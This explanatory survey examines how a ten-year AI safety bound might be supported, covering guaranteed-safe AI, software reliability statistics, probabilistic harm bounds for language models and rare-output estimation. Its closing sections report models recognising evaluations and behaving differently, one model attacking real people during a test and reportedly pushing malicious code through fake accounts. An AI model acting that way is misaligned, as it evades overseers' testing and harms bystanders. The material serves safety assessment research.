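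But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A single internal feature that lowers a network's estimate of harm whenever a certain topic comes up could cause all 20 errors at once. R might then be much larger than the result of the multiplication. Bengio and colleagues use C to allow for another common cause, in which training happens to favour some feature that dangerous predictors share. They argue that C is probably small because training never directly rewards harmful consequences. This is a reason to expect few dangerous predictors, but it doesn't provide a number for a safety claim.

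The bound also covers only part of what such a claim requires. It excludes deliberate misuse and mistakes that result from too little data or computation. It measures harm by the ideal predictions that the data support, which may miss a real hazard if the data contain too little about it. It applies to the outcome of training, not to ten years of use. If the chance of a dangerous predictor were at most 1 percent, and the chance of harm from any other predictor over ten years were at most 4 percent, the total would be at most 5 percent. The 2026 theorem addresses only the first of these chances, so the second would need a separate argument.

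### Whether anyone can model people and biology

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that nobody has a validated model of people, institutions or living things. Even physics, chemistry and biology lack a complete set of symbolic rules. With such rules, a verifier would still need accurate data about starting conditions, such as the state of a particular person's cells.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that scientists cannot identify about 40 percent of human RNA, and that the proofs some researchers want would also require quantum chemistry. He calls this "so wildly past the state of the art" that he has trouble describing it.

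Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the objection, acknowledging that even a perfect model of physics couldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that scientists have to learn from data. They also doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate, interpretable model of human behaviour, since such a model would itself be a general AI.

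The proposed model lists a range of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting what that person will do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. For example, someone could prove that a power-grid controller prevents a blackout whichever buttons the operators press. The proof doesn't depend on the operators' psychology, but it works only because the control room has a limited number of buttons.

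The method is harder to apply to an AI that gives advice to millions of people. If the model includes every possible human behaviour, it includes people who cause a disaster whatever the AI tells them, so the verifier can't prove a useful bound. If the model includes only reasonable behaviour, it may leave out the person who misuses the advice. Someone has to judge which behaviours to include between these extremes, and needs evidence about how people behave to do so.

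Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the objection would apply to every strategy for making AI safe, since all of them rely on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. Stated assumptions are better than hidden ones because critics can examine them line by line. But they may still be too inaccurate to support a figure such as 5 percent. The verifier can account for known uncertainty, including the chance that the model is wrong, but someone has to estimate that chance too.

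Their other reply is that many scenarios in which people lose control involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. Such an AI must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But the AI needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, and it can choose one that is easy to predict, while a verifier has to cover every output it approves and every way people might respond. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit.

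In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that people often mistake a world model for a simulator. A model that can't predict the weather in 15 years might still support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. The proof could use general laws to show, for instance, that the atmosphere is very unlikely to contain enough energy for three. Dalrymple expects such laws to be simple, because successful scientific theories usually are. He thinks many thousands of scientists, with help from AI, could check the assumptions, even if the proofs were too long for anyone to follow.

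This reply is convincing for power grids, aircraft and factories, where physical laws limit what can happen. It is less convincing for institutions and persuasion, because no comparable law limits, for example, how many people a message can mislead.

For harder subjects, Dalrymple proposes verifying something narrower. To protect people from an engineered virus, he would have an AI design an automated factory for protective equipment and prove that the factory makes only masks, rather than try to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. He would also restrict a very capable AI to problems with exactly one correct answer, so that it couldn't hide a message or a flaw in its choice among several good ones. A mask design would need perhaps 50 ranked criteria to leave only one best answer. He estimates that tasks of this kind account for 5 to 12 percent of GDP. The rest, which includes most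 of what people now ask general-purpose AI to do, would have no such guarantee.

Defenders of the programme also expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and AI systems have become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This progress helps the verifier more than the world model. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to understand and audit.

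### Dalrymple's change of strategy

Dalrymple announced a new direction in April 2026 and explained it in the same podcast interview. He no longer expects guaranteed safe AI to prevent the release of dangerous systems. He said he still thought it was technically feasible, and his doubts concern politics and time.

From 2022 to 2025, his plan was to develop a safe method of using AI and then have governments make sure that everyone with enough computing power used it or something equivalent. He now thinks that countries won't agree to slow down. He cites a Reuters report from late 2025 on a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced computer chips. He argues that the project gives China's leaders a reason to keep racing whether or not it succeeds. He also estimated in 2022 that the research would take 5 to 10 years. It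 could still be finished between 2027 and 2032, but he thinks it needed to be ready by now to prevent the danger.

He has also become more optimistic about AI itself. He expects rogue systems but also many aligned ones, and he puts the risk of catastrophe below 5 percent. This figure is a degree of belief based largely on his own conversations with AI models, and he says he can't pass the evidence on to others. It is therefore very different from the kind of bound his 2024 paper called for. He now wants formal methods to help aligned AI systems prove things to one another so that they can cooperate against rogue ones.

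Safeguarded AI, the British programme that Dalrymple led, continues with funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million and lists Nora Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical adviser. He had run the programme for almost three years, according to ARIA (2026).

The programme's aims had begun to change before Dalrymple left. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that ARIA had dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for writing models and proofs because general-purpose AI was improving so fast that he expected it to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for this work went into tools for modelling and verification instead. The programme had also originally aimed to build agreement that powerful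 AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

The programme is due to run until the end of 2027, and its first priority is cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Some of this work is on containing AI agents. Ammann points to earlier successes such as seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including aboard a crewed helicopter. A proof that an AI agent can't break out of its software container could support part of a ten-year safety claim. The claim would still need evidence about how people use the outputs the container lets through.

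## The view that a bound can be inferred from tests and operating records

Evidence can also come from observing people use a system and counting failures. This requires no equations for human behaviour or cell biology, because a record of real use already includes their effects. Rutt proposed sending a language model a million inputs to get this kind of evidence. If none caused a failure, one could calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, given some assumptions.

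### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through n trials without a failure, and each trial independently has the same unknown chance p of failing. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean record would take a great deal of luck. The upper bound on p at 95 percent confidence is the value at which the record would have a probability of only 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

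When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), which is about 0.05 when np is 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

A million trials without a failure would bound the chance of failure at about 3 in a million per input. A system that acts once a day takes 3,650 actions in ten years, so its chance of failing in that time would be at most about 1.1 percent. Rutt's test would easily support the ten-year claim if the test inputs resembled the real ones. For a system that takes a million actions a day, the same bound would allow about 11,000 failures in ten years.

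A tester could also treat a whole decade as one trial. Since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05, it takes 59 independent decades without the harmful event to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its chance is at most 5 percent per decade. Nobody can wait that long, but if the hazard is constant, one year of operation is as informative as any other. The tester then needs about 584 failure-free system-years, which could come from 584 systems running for a year or about 7,000 running for a month. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 925 system-years at the same confidence level. Requiring 99 percent confidence with no failures would raise it to about 898.

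The assumption of a constant hazard matters most when the trials are short. A month's record from 7,000 systems contains no direct evidence about a danger that appears only in the third year.

### Why many copies are not many trials

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Copies of one AI system are unlikely to be, because they have the same weaknesses and meet many of the same conditions at the same time. Suppose a certain kind of financial panic occurs once every 20 years on average, and the system causes a disaster whenever one occurs. If 584 copies run for a year, together they provide only one year of evidence about panics. There is a 95 percent chance that no panic occurs that year and every copy has a clean record, yet the chance of disaster over ten years is about 39 percent.

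Successive runs of a single system may also depend on each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models software in which one failure changes the chance that the next run fails too. Suppose a program fails once in 1,000 runs on average, but its failures come in bursts of about ten, so a burst starts only about once in 10,000 runs. If the failures were independent, the program would have a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 runs without one. With bursts, the chance is about 74 percent, so a failure-free record of that length is weak evidence of reliability.

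Running more copies also increases the number of systems that can cause harm. If a company runs 1,000 copies and claims that none of them will cause the harmful event within ten years, the hazard for each copy must be 1,000 times lower than if it ran only one. Showing this requires about 584,000 failure-free system-years, which 1,000 copies would take 584 years to accumulate. A larger fleet needs proportionally more evidence, so collecting it takes just as long. Extra copies reduce that time only if they run in tests where they can do no harm.

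### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, examined this problem for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement that software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

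They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

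Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Testing for independence isn't practical in very reliable software. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

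These results don't rule out the ten-year claim for a single system. Butler and Finelli call software ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and consider that level impossible to demonstrate by testing. The ten-year claim allows a failure about once in 1.7 million hours, which they would classify as moderate reliability. They also found that testing can succeed even for ultrareliable systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test could be assessed against the aviation requirement in about 16 months. But the claim that no copy in a large fleet will ever cause a catastrophe falls in the range they considered impossible to demonstrate by testing.

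Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using degrees of belief. They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The observer's probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is therefore an even chance of another 1,000. By this formula, an observer would need 190 failure-free system-years to be 95 percent sure that the next ten will also be failure-free. The rule of three gives a higher figure, 584, because it is stricter. It requires enough evidence to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every failure rate that is too high, whereas the formula averages over all the rates the system might have.

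Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims very high reliability after a short test must have believed in it strongly beforehand. In their example, an observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only 1,000 essentially has to start with that belief.

Repairs bring diminishing returns because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. One such fault barely affects a ten-year claim, but about 25 of them together would reach the entire hazard of 0.51 percent a year that the claim allows. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule that out by testing is to run the repaired program for a long time.

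Bishop and Bloomfield, two British safety engineers, showed in 1996 how to turn this reasoning into a bound. A fault that would cause failures at a rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of remaining undiscovered after a time t, so it contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. Frequent faults contribute little because testers have probably found them, and rare faults contribute little because they are rare. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), so a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

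N / (et).

If a system starts with 100 faults and engineers correctly repair each one when it appears, its yearly hazard will be low enough to meet the ten-year claim after about 7,200 system-years. If it starts with one fault, this takes about 72 system-years. Programmers can estimate the initial number of faults from their experience with similar software, but there is no agreed way to count the faults in a neural network.

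### Starting from a partial belief

The main reply to these results is to combine the test record with other evidence. Bayes' rule can do this, but the assessor must give a probability for every possible failure rate before testing begins, and few people can do so credibly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method then considers every set of starting probabilities that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

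A small doubt about a claim can account for nearly all of the worst-case chance of failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who is unsure whether a claim about a system is true. Suppose the expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, but doesn't know how often it fails if that claim is false. In the worst case, a false claim means the system fails every time. The overall chance of failure on the next use is then about 1 percent, a hundred times the rate in the claim.

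Test results can reduce such doubt, because a system that always failed would not pass even one test. After a long clean record, the worst case is therefore a failure rate low enough for the system to have passed by luck, but high enough to cause trouble later.

The assessor also needs sufficiently detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. If the log records only that the monitor failed, the assessor doesn't know which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor's conclusions can then be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor assumes the worst about the missing details.

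Even classifying a single decision can be difficult. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Finding out which means reconstructing what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, usually with a simulation. So when a safety device can change the outcome, a record of real use depends partly on a model.

### The probability that a system has no fault

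Even a system with a low failure rate is more likely to fail at least once over a longer period. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) considers a safety device that must work every time it is needed. To be 99 percent sure that it will work 100 times in a row, an engineer needs its failure rate to be about 1 in 10,000 or lower. The rate must be about 1 in 100,000 or lower for 1,000 uses, and 1 in a million or lower for 10,000 uses.

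But if the engineer is 99 percent sure that the device has no relevant fault, they can be at least 99 percent sure that it will never fail, however often it is used. Zhao and colleagues call this confidence the probability of perfection. A perfect program in this sense may be slow or awkward, but it never produces the failure in question.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine such a belief with a clean operating record. Let P be the starting probability that the system has no relevant fault. If it does have one, suppose that it fails with probability q in each trial. After m clean trials, the probability of getting through k more is

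[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(m + k)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^m].

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a single value of q gives the lowest possible chance of future operation without failure, so the assessor can use that value without claiming to know the real one. If P is 50 percent and the system has run for a year without failure, the chance of another year without failure is above 80 percent. If P is 90 percent, it is above 95 percent.

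Under the formula, a stronger starting belief greatly reduces the failure-free operation needed to support the ten-year claim. With a 50 percent belief that the system has no relevant fault, about 50 failure-free system-years are enough for a 95 percent degree of belief that the next ten years will also be failure-free. With a 90 percent belief, a little over three system-years are enough. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who started with no idea of the failure rate, needed 190 system-years.

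The difference grows as the period gets longer. After 50 years without a failure, that observer would give the system an 83 percent chance of getting through the next ten years but only a 33 percent chance of getting through the next hundred. Someone who started with even odds that the system had no relevant fault would give it at least a 75 percent chance of getting through the hundred years, and at least a 50 percent chance for any period, however long. If an observer is certain that the failure rate is above zero, even if very low, the chance of getting through falls toward zero as the period lengthens.

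The belief needs its own justification. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that good engineering practice is evidence about whether a program has faults, not about how often it will fail. Careful design, proofs and inspections aim to remove all faults, but if one remains, they give no reason to expect a failure rate of, say, one in a million rather than one in a thousand.

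A developer's earlier products can add confidence in a new one, but only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper considers a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. An observer who started with no opinion about the method should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, which is 90 percent after eight successes and 95 percent after 18. Strigini and Povyakalo add that nobody can be certain the earlier products had no faults, even if they have run for a long time without failing. They show that one can allow for this by treating such products as nearly faultless.

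This argument suits a short program that engineers have analysed completely much better than it suits a large language model, which chooses each token partly at random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) notes that even after safety training, the probability of a harmful response is rarely exactly zero. The argument starts from the assessor's probability that the system is perfect, which is close to zero if the assessor is nearly certain that the model can produce the harmful output.

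### A faultless guard around a faulty system

The guard around an AI system may be simple enough to have no faults, even if the system itself has some. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse this arrangement for ordinary safety equipment, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. One channel is complicated and presumably has faults. The other is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none. The equipment fails only if both channels fail at once.

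Littlewood and Rushby avoid having to estimate how often the two channels fail on the same inputs. They make the most pessimistic assumption, that if the simple channel has any fault, it fails whenever the complicated one does. Zhao and colleagues give the resulting bound:

chance that both fail ≤ chance that the complicated channel fails × chance that the simple one has a fault.

If the complicated channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the simple one has a 1 percent chance of having a fault, they fail together at most once in 100,000 uses. Engineers can estimate the first number by testing and the second from analysis and past experience. In practice neither number is certain, but an assessor can add the doubts about each, so someone who is 95 percent sure of both numbers individually can be at least 90 percent sure of their product.

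For an AI system, the simple channel, or guard, might be a software container or a switch that cuts off the system's access to other machines. The multiplication assumes that whether the guard has a fault is independent of whether the AI system attempts harm. This would be false if the system searched for weaknesses and attempted harm only after finding one. But the harms that the guard prevents can happen only if it has a fault, so the chance of such harm over ten years is no higher than the chance of a fault, whatever the system does. If the chance of a fault is at most 5 percent, the ten-year claim holds for these harms without any test of the AI system.

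This approach is the best way to get a bound over a long period, but it covers only harms that a simple device can block. Bad medical advice, for example, reaches people through the channel they use to talk to the system, so evidence about such harms has to come from the system's own outputs.

### Bounds for a single prompt

Nazeri and colleagues bound the chance that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. They start with ordinary sampling. They send the same prompt repeatedly, use a classifier to label each response as harmful or harmless, and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion. If none of n responses is harmful, the upper end of the range is

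1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95 percent confidence this is about 3.7/n, slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because the method divides the allowed error between an upper and a lower bound.

The paper's new contribution is a better lower bound. It treats all possible responses as a tree that branches at each token and explores the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. It chooses these branches by comparing the model's internal activity with its typical activity during harmful responses. It then adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the harmful branches it finds. This sum can never exceed the true probability of harm, so the lower bound is valid even when a poor choice of branches makes it less useful.

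In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for the ingredients of an explosive. A response counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, sampling at the model's standard level of randomness found no harmful responses and gave an upper bound of 5.2 percent on the probability of one. A search for harmful responses proved that the true probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

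Adding up harmful paths can only show that a model is unsafe, as with Kaminski and Katoen's coin-flipping programs. The upper bound that a safety claim needs still comes from sampling. That bound also covers only one prompt, and a low bound for one wording may not hold for another. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that small changes in the format of a prompt make leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5 to 20 percent of the time.

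### Bounds for a range of inputs

Levy and Perl propose a certificate that covers many inputs. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and define the conditions in which the system must work. Developers would then test whether the system stays within that limit, without needing access to its inner workings.

The test, which Levy and colleagues developed earlier for networks that classify inputs, examines how confident a network is in wrong answers:

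1. Choose an input that the network classifies correctly, such as an image of a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies, for instance with glare or noise.
3. For each copy, record the network's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
5. Use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.
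6. Repeat this for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

The bell curve lets the tester estimate the chance of a failure that never occurred in the sample. On 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact calculation is possible, the estimates were within one percentage point of the exact value and took less than 16 minutes. The scores of language models often didn't follow a bell curve when the testers introduced typing errors. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer applies then, though the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points in the cases they report.

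This accuracy is enough for a system that fails 5 percent of the time. But Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an automatic braking system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, though they don't measure the failure rate of a real one. An error of one percentage point is 10 million times larger than one in a billion, and a curve that fits thousands of ordinary scores may be badly wrong about a score that rare.

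One proposal is to calculate the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 26,492 simulated runs for a margin of error of 0.01 but about 2.6 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion. If no failures occurred, about 4.6 billion trials would be enough for 99 percent confidence, because the rule of three and its variants work much better than Hoeffding's inequality for rare events. Either calculation gives a failure rate per altered image, and converting it to a rate per hour of driving requires further assumptions about what the car will encounter.

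The certificate covers a fixed range of conditions, each with a stated frequency. It excludes deliberate attacks and expires when the developer changes the system. A ten-year claim would need evidence that the car would stay within the certified conditions for ten years.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, include the difference between tests and reality in the bound itself. They consider robots, self-driving cars and other AI systems with physical bodies. Developers would first use formal proofs to show that the system is safe in as many situations as possible. For the rest, they would have to show that

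failure rate in simulation + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < acceptable risk.

The system gap is the error caused by the simulated robot behaving differently from the real one, and the environment gap is the error caused by differences between the simulated and real surroundings. Suppose a simulation gives a failure rate of 1 percent, with a sampling error of 0.5 percentage points and gaps of 1 and 2 points. The total is 4.5 percent, just below a limit of 5 percent. Running the simulation longer can remove at most the half point of sampling error.

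He and colleagues present this as a research plan and don't calculate the total for a real system. They suggest measuring the gaps by comparing simulated and real situations, but acknowledge that this is difficult when a situation has many variables. The plan's main advantage is that a developer who leaves out one of the gaps can no longer claim to have a bound. Like Levy and Perl's certificate, the bound covers a distribution of situations rather than a period of time, although a situation can include a sequence of events.

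### Behaviours too rare to sample

A behaviour that occurs once in 100 million requests will probably not appear in a test of a million, but a popular AI system may produce it every day. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton began a line of research on estimating the probability of outputs too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

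One common approach is importance sampling, in which the tester makes the rare event more frequent and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Nazeri and colleagues report that Angell and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions. Suppose an unsafe version gives harmful responses 10 percent of the time, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely to give each of them. Among 1,000 responses from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. The tester counts each as one hundred-thousandth of a response and divides the total by 1,000, which gives an estimated harmful response rate of one in a million for the real model. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need millions of responses to find even a few harmful ones.

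The estimate can be much too low if the real model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. Suppose the real model fails in one particular way once in 10,000 responses, and the unsafe version almost never fails that way. The tester will probably miss this failure and report a rate of one in a million, and the sample will contain no sign of the error. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate is not an upper bound.

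Another approach extrapolates from the worst cases in a test sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each prompt is to produce an unwanted behaviour, even if it doesn't do so in the test. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the sample grows, and they use this trend to forecast the highest probability among the much larger number of prompts that a model will receive in use. Hydrologists use similar methods to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

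He and colleagues discuss extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind such forecasts, in connection with car crashes. An analyst can measure how narrowly cars avoid one another and extrapolate from these near misses to collisions. The researchers warn that the theory's assumptions often fail in practice and that errors in fitting the curve can distort the result. A forecast from ordinary prompts may also miss a danger that has a different cause from the milder failures in the sample.

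Nazeri and colleagues object that both lines of work provide only estimates, with no guarantee of accuracy. Angell and colleagues' method gives an estimate for a given prompt or set of prompts, while Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour for a larger number of prompts from the same source. The forecast comes closest to covering a period of deployment, since a developer can convert a number of requests into weeks or months of use. However, it covers that period only if people keep sending the same kinds of requests.

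### From one request to ten years

A developer can turn a bound on the risk of each action into a bound on the risk over a period by adding up the bounds for all the actions, as with Bengio and colleagues' guardrail. The sum is a valid bound even if the actions depend on one another, but the developer has to know how many actions there will be.

For a system that takes a million actions a day, a clean test would have to cover about 213 billion actions, equivalent to the 584 years of operation, to support the ten-year claim with 95 percent confidence. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster and cheaper computers had made very long tests more practical. They argued that the main doubts are then whether the test setup is realistic and whether the person or program that judges each output's correctness can be trusted.

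No group of people could read 213 billion outputs, so the judge would have to be a program. If it recognised only half of all harmful actions, whatever their type, the developer would need twice as many clean results for the same bound. If it never recognised one type of harm, no number of clean results would give a bound on that type.

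## Whether evidence gathered today holds for ten years

Even judging all 213 billion outputs perfectly would show only how the system behaved during the test. To extend the result to the tenth year, a developer must assume that the hazard will stay the same or change predictably, that the system will behave in use as it did in the test, and that nobody will change the system or its surroundings in ways that affect its safety.

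### Whether failure is certain in the end

A well-known argument, usually associated with Yampolskiy, is that no error rate above zero is low enough, because a system with some chance of failing at every step must eventually fail if it keeps running.

If the hazard is constant, the chance of avoiding failure falls towards zero over time, however small the hazard is. At the 0.51 percent a year that the ten-year claim allows, that chance is about 60 percent over a century and 0.6 percent over a thousand years.

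The argument fails if the hazard shrinks fast enough. Suppose it is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance of ever failing can't exceed the sum of the yearly hazards, which is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2 percent.

The system therefore has at least a 98 percent chance of never failing, even though its hazard is above zero every year. In general, a system has some chance of lasting forever if and only if no year's hazard is 100 percent and the yearly hazards add up to a finite total.

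A falling hazard may not be enough to prevent eventual failure. If the hazard is 1 percent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of that in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit, and the system is certain to fail eventually. Yet it has a 97 percent chance of getting through the first ten years, and its chance of having failed reaches one half only after more than 10²⁹ years. The certainty of eventual failure is therefore a weak objection to a safety claim about a fixed period.

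A rising hazard is a greater threat to such a claim. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent in the first year and doubles every year. The system has about a 97 percent chance of getting through the first five years but only about a 28 percent chance of getting through all ten, because the hazard reaches 51 percent in the tenth year.

Three years without a failure would barely help to distinguish a steady hazard from one that doubles every year. The chance of such a record is 99.7 percent if the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year, and 99.3 percent if it starts there and doubles. A thousand independent copies would be more informative, because the doubling hazard would produce about one, two and four failures in successive years, while the steady hazard would produce about one each year. But if each failure is a catastrophe, seven would be too many to accept for the sake of learning the trend.

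The yearly hazard can rise even while the system improves. Suppose a developer halves the chance of harm per action every year while use of the system triples. The hazard then grows by half each year. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it reaches 3.8 percent in the tenth year, even though each action is by then about 500 times safer. The chance of getting through the decade without harm is about 89 percent, which is too low for the ten-year claim.

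Trends do not have to be smooth either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the AI company's own models, notes as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

### Tests that a model recognises

Even if a system's hazard rate stayed constant, testing would be of little use if it measured the wrong rate. This can happen when a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it detects that it is being tested, and behaves differently than it would in deployment.

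*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on the institute's tests of models before their release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in November 2026.

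The 96 percent figure doesn't measure how misleading the tests are. A model that suspected a test just as often in real conversations would have no way to treat tests and real conversations differently. A model might also suspect a test without changing its behavior.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to what a safety claim needs, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic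 gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that mistakes reality for a test may therefore do real harm because it thinks its actions will not hurt anyone.

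However, mistaken belief doesn't explain all of the attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. AISI found that two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not spontaneously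 try to sabotage safety research. However, it could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed their behaviour, and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

### What behavioural tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro's 2026 paper turns this difficulty into a theorem. It makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour may depend on cues that are correlated with testing, such as the style of the prompts.
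3. There are two possible models that behave identically in every interaction the evaluator can observe but differently in others.

Every possible set of test results is then equally likely from either model, so no analysis of the results can distinguish the models better than guessing.

The theorem depends most on the third assumption, that a well-behaved model has a badly behaved double. The theorem doesn't show that training ever produces the double, or how often. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a limit that holds only if the assumptions do, and accepts that tests can find failures and measure how often a model complies under the conditions tested.

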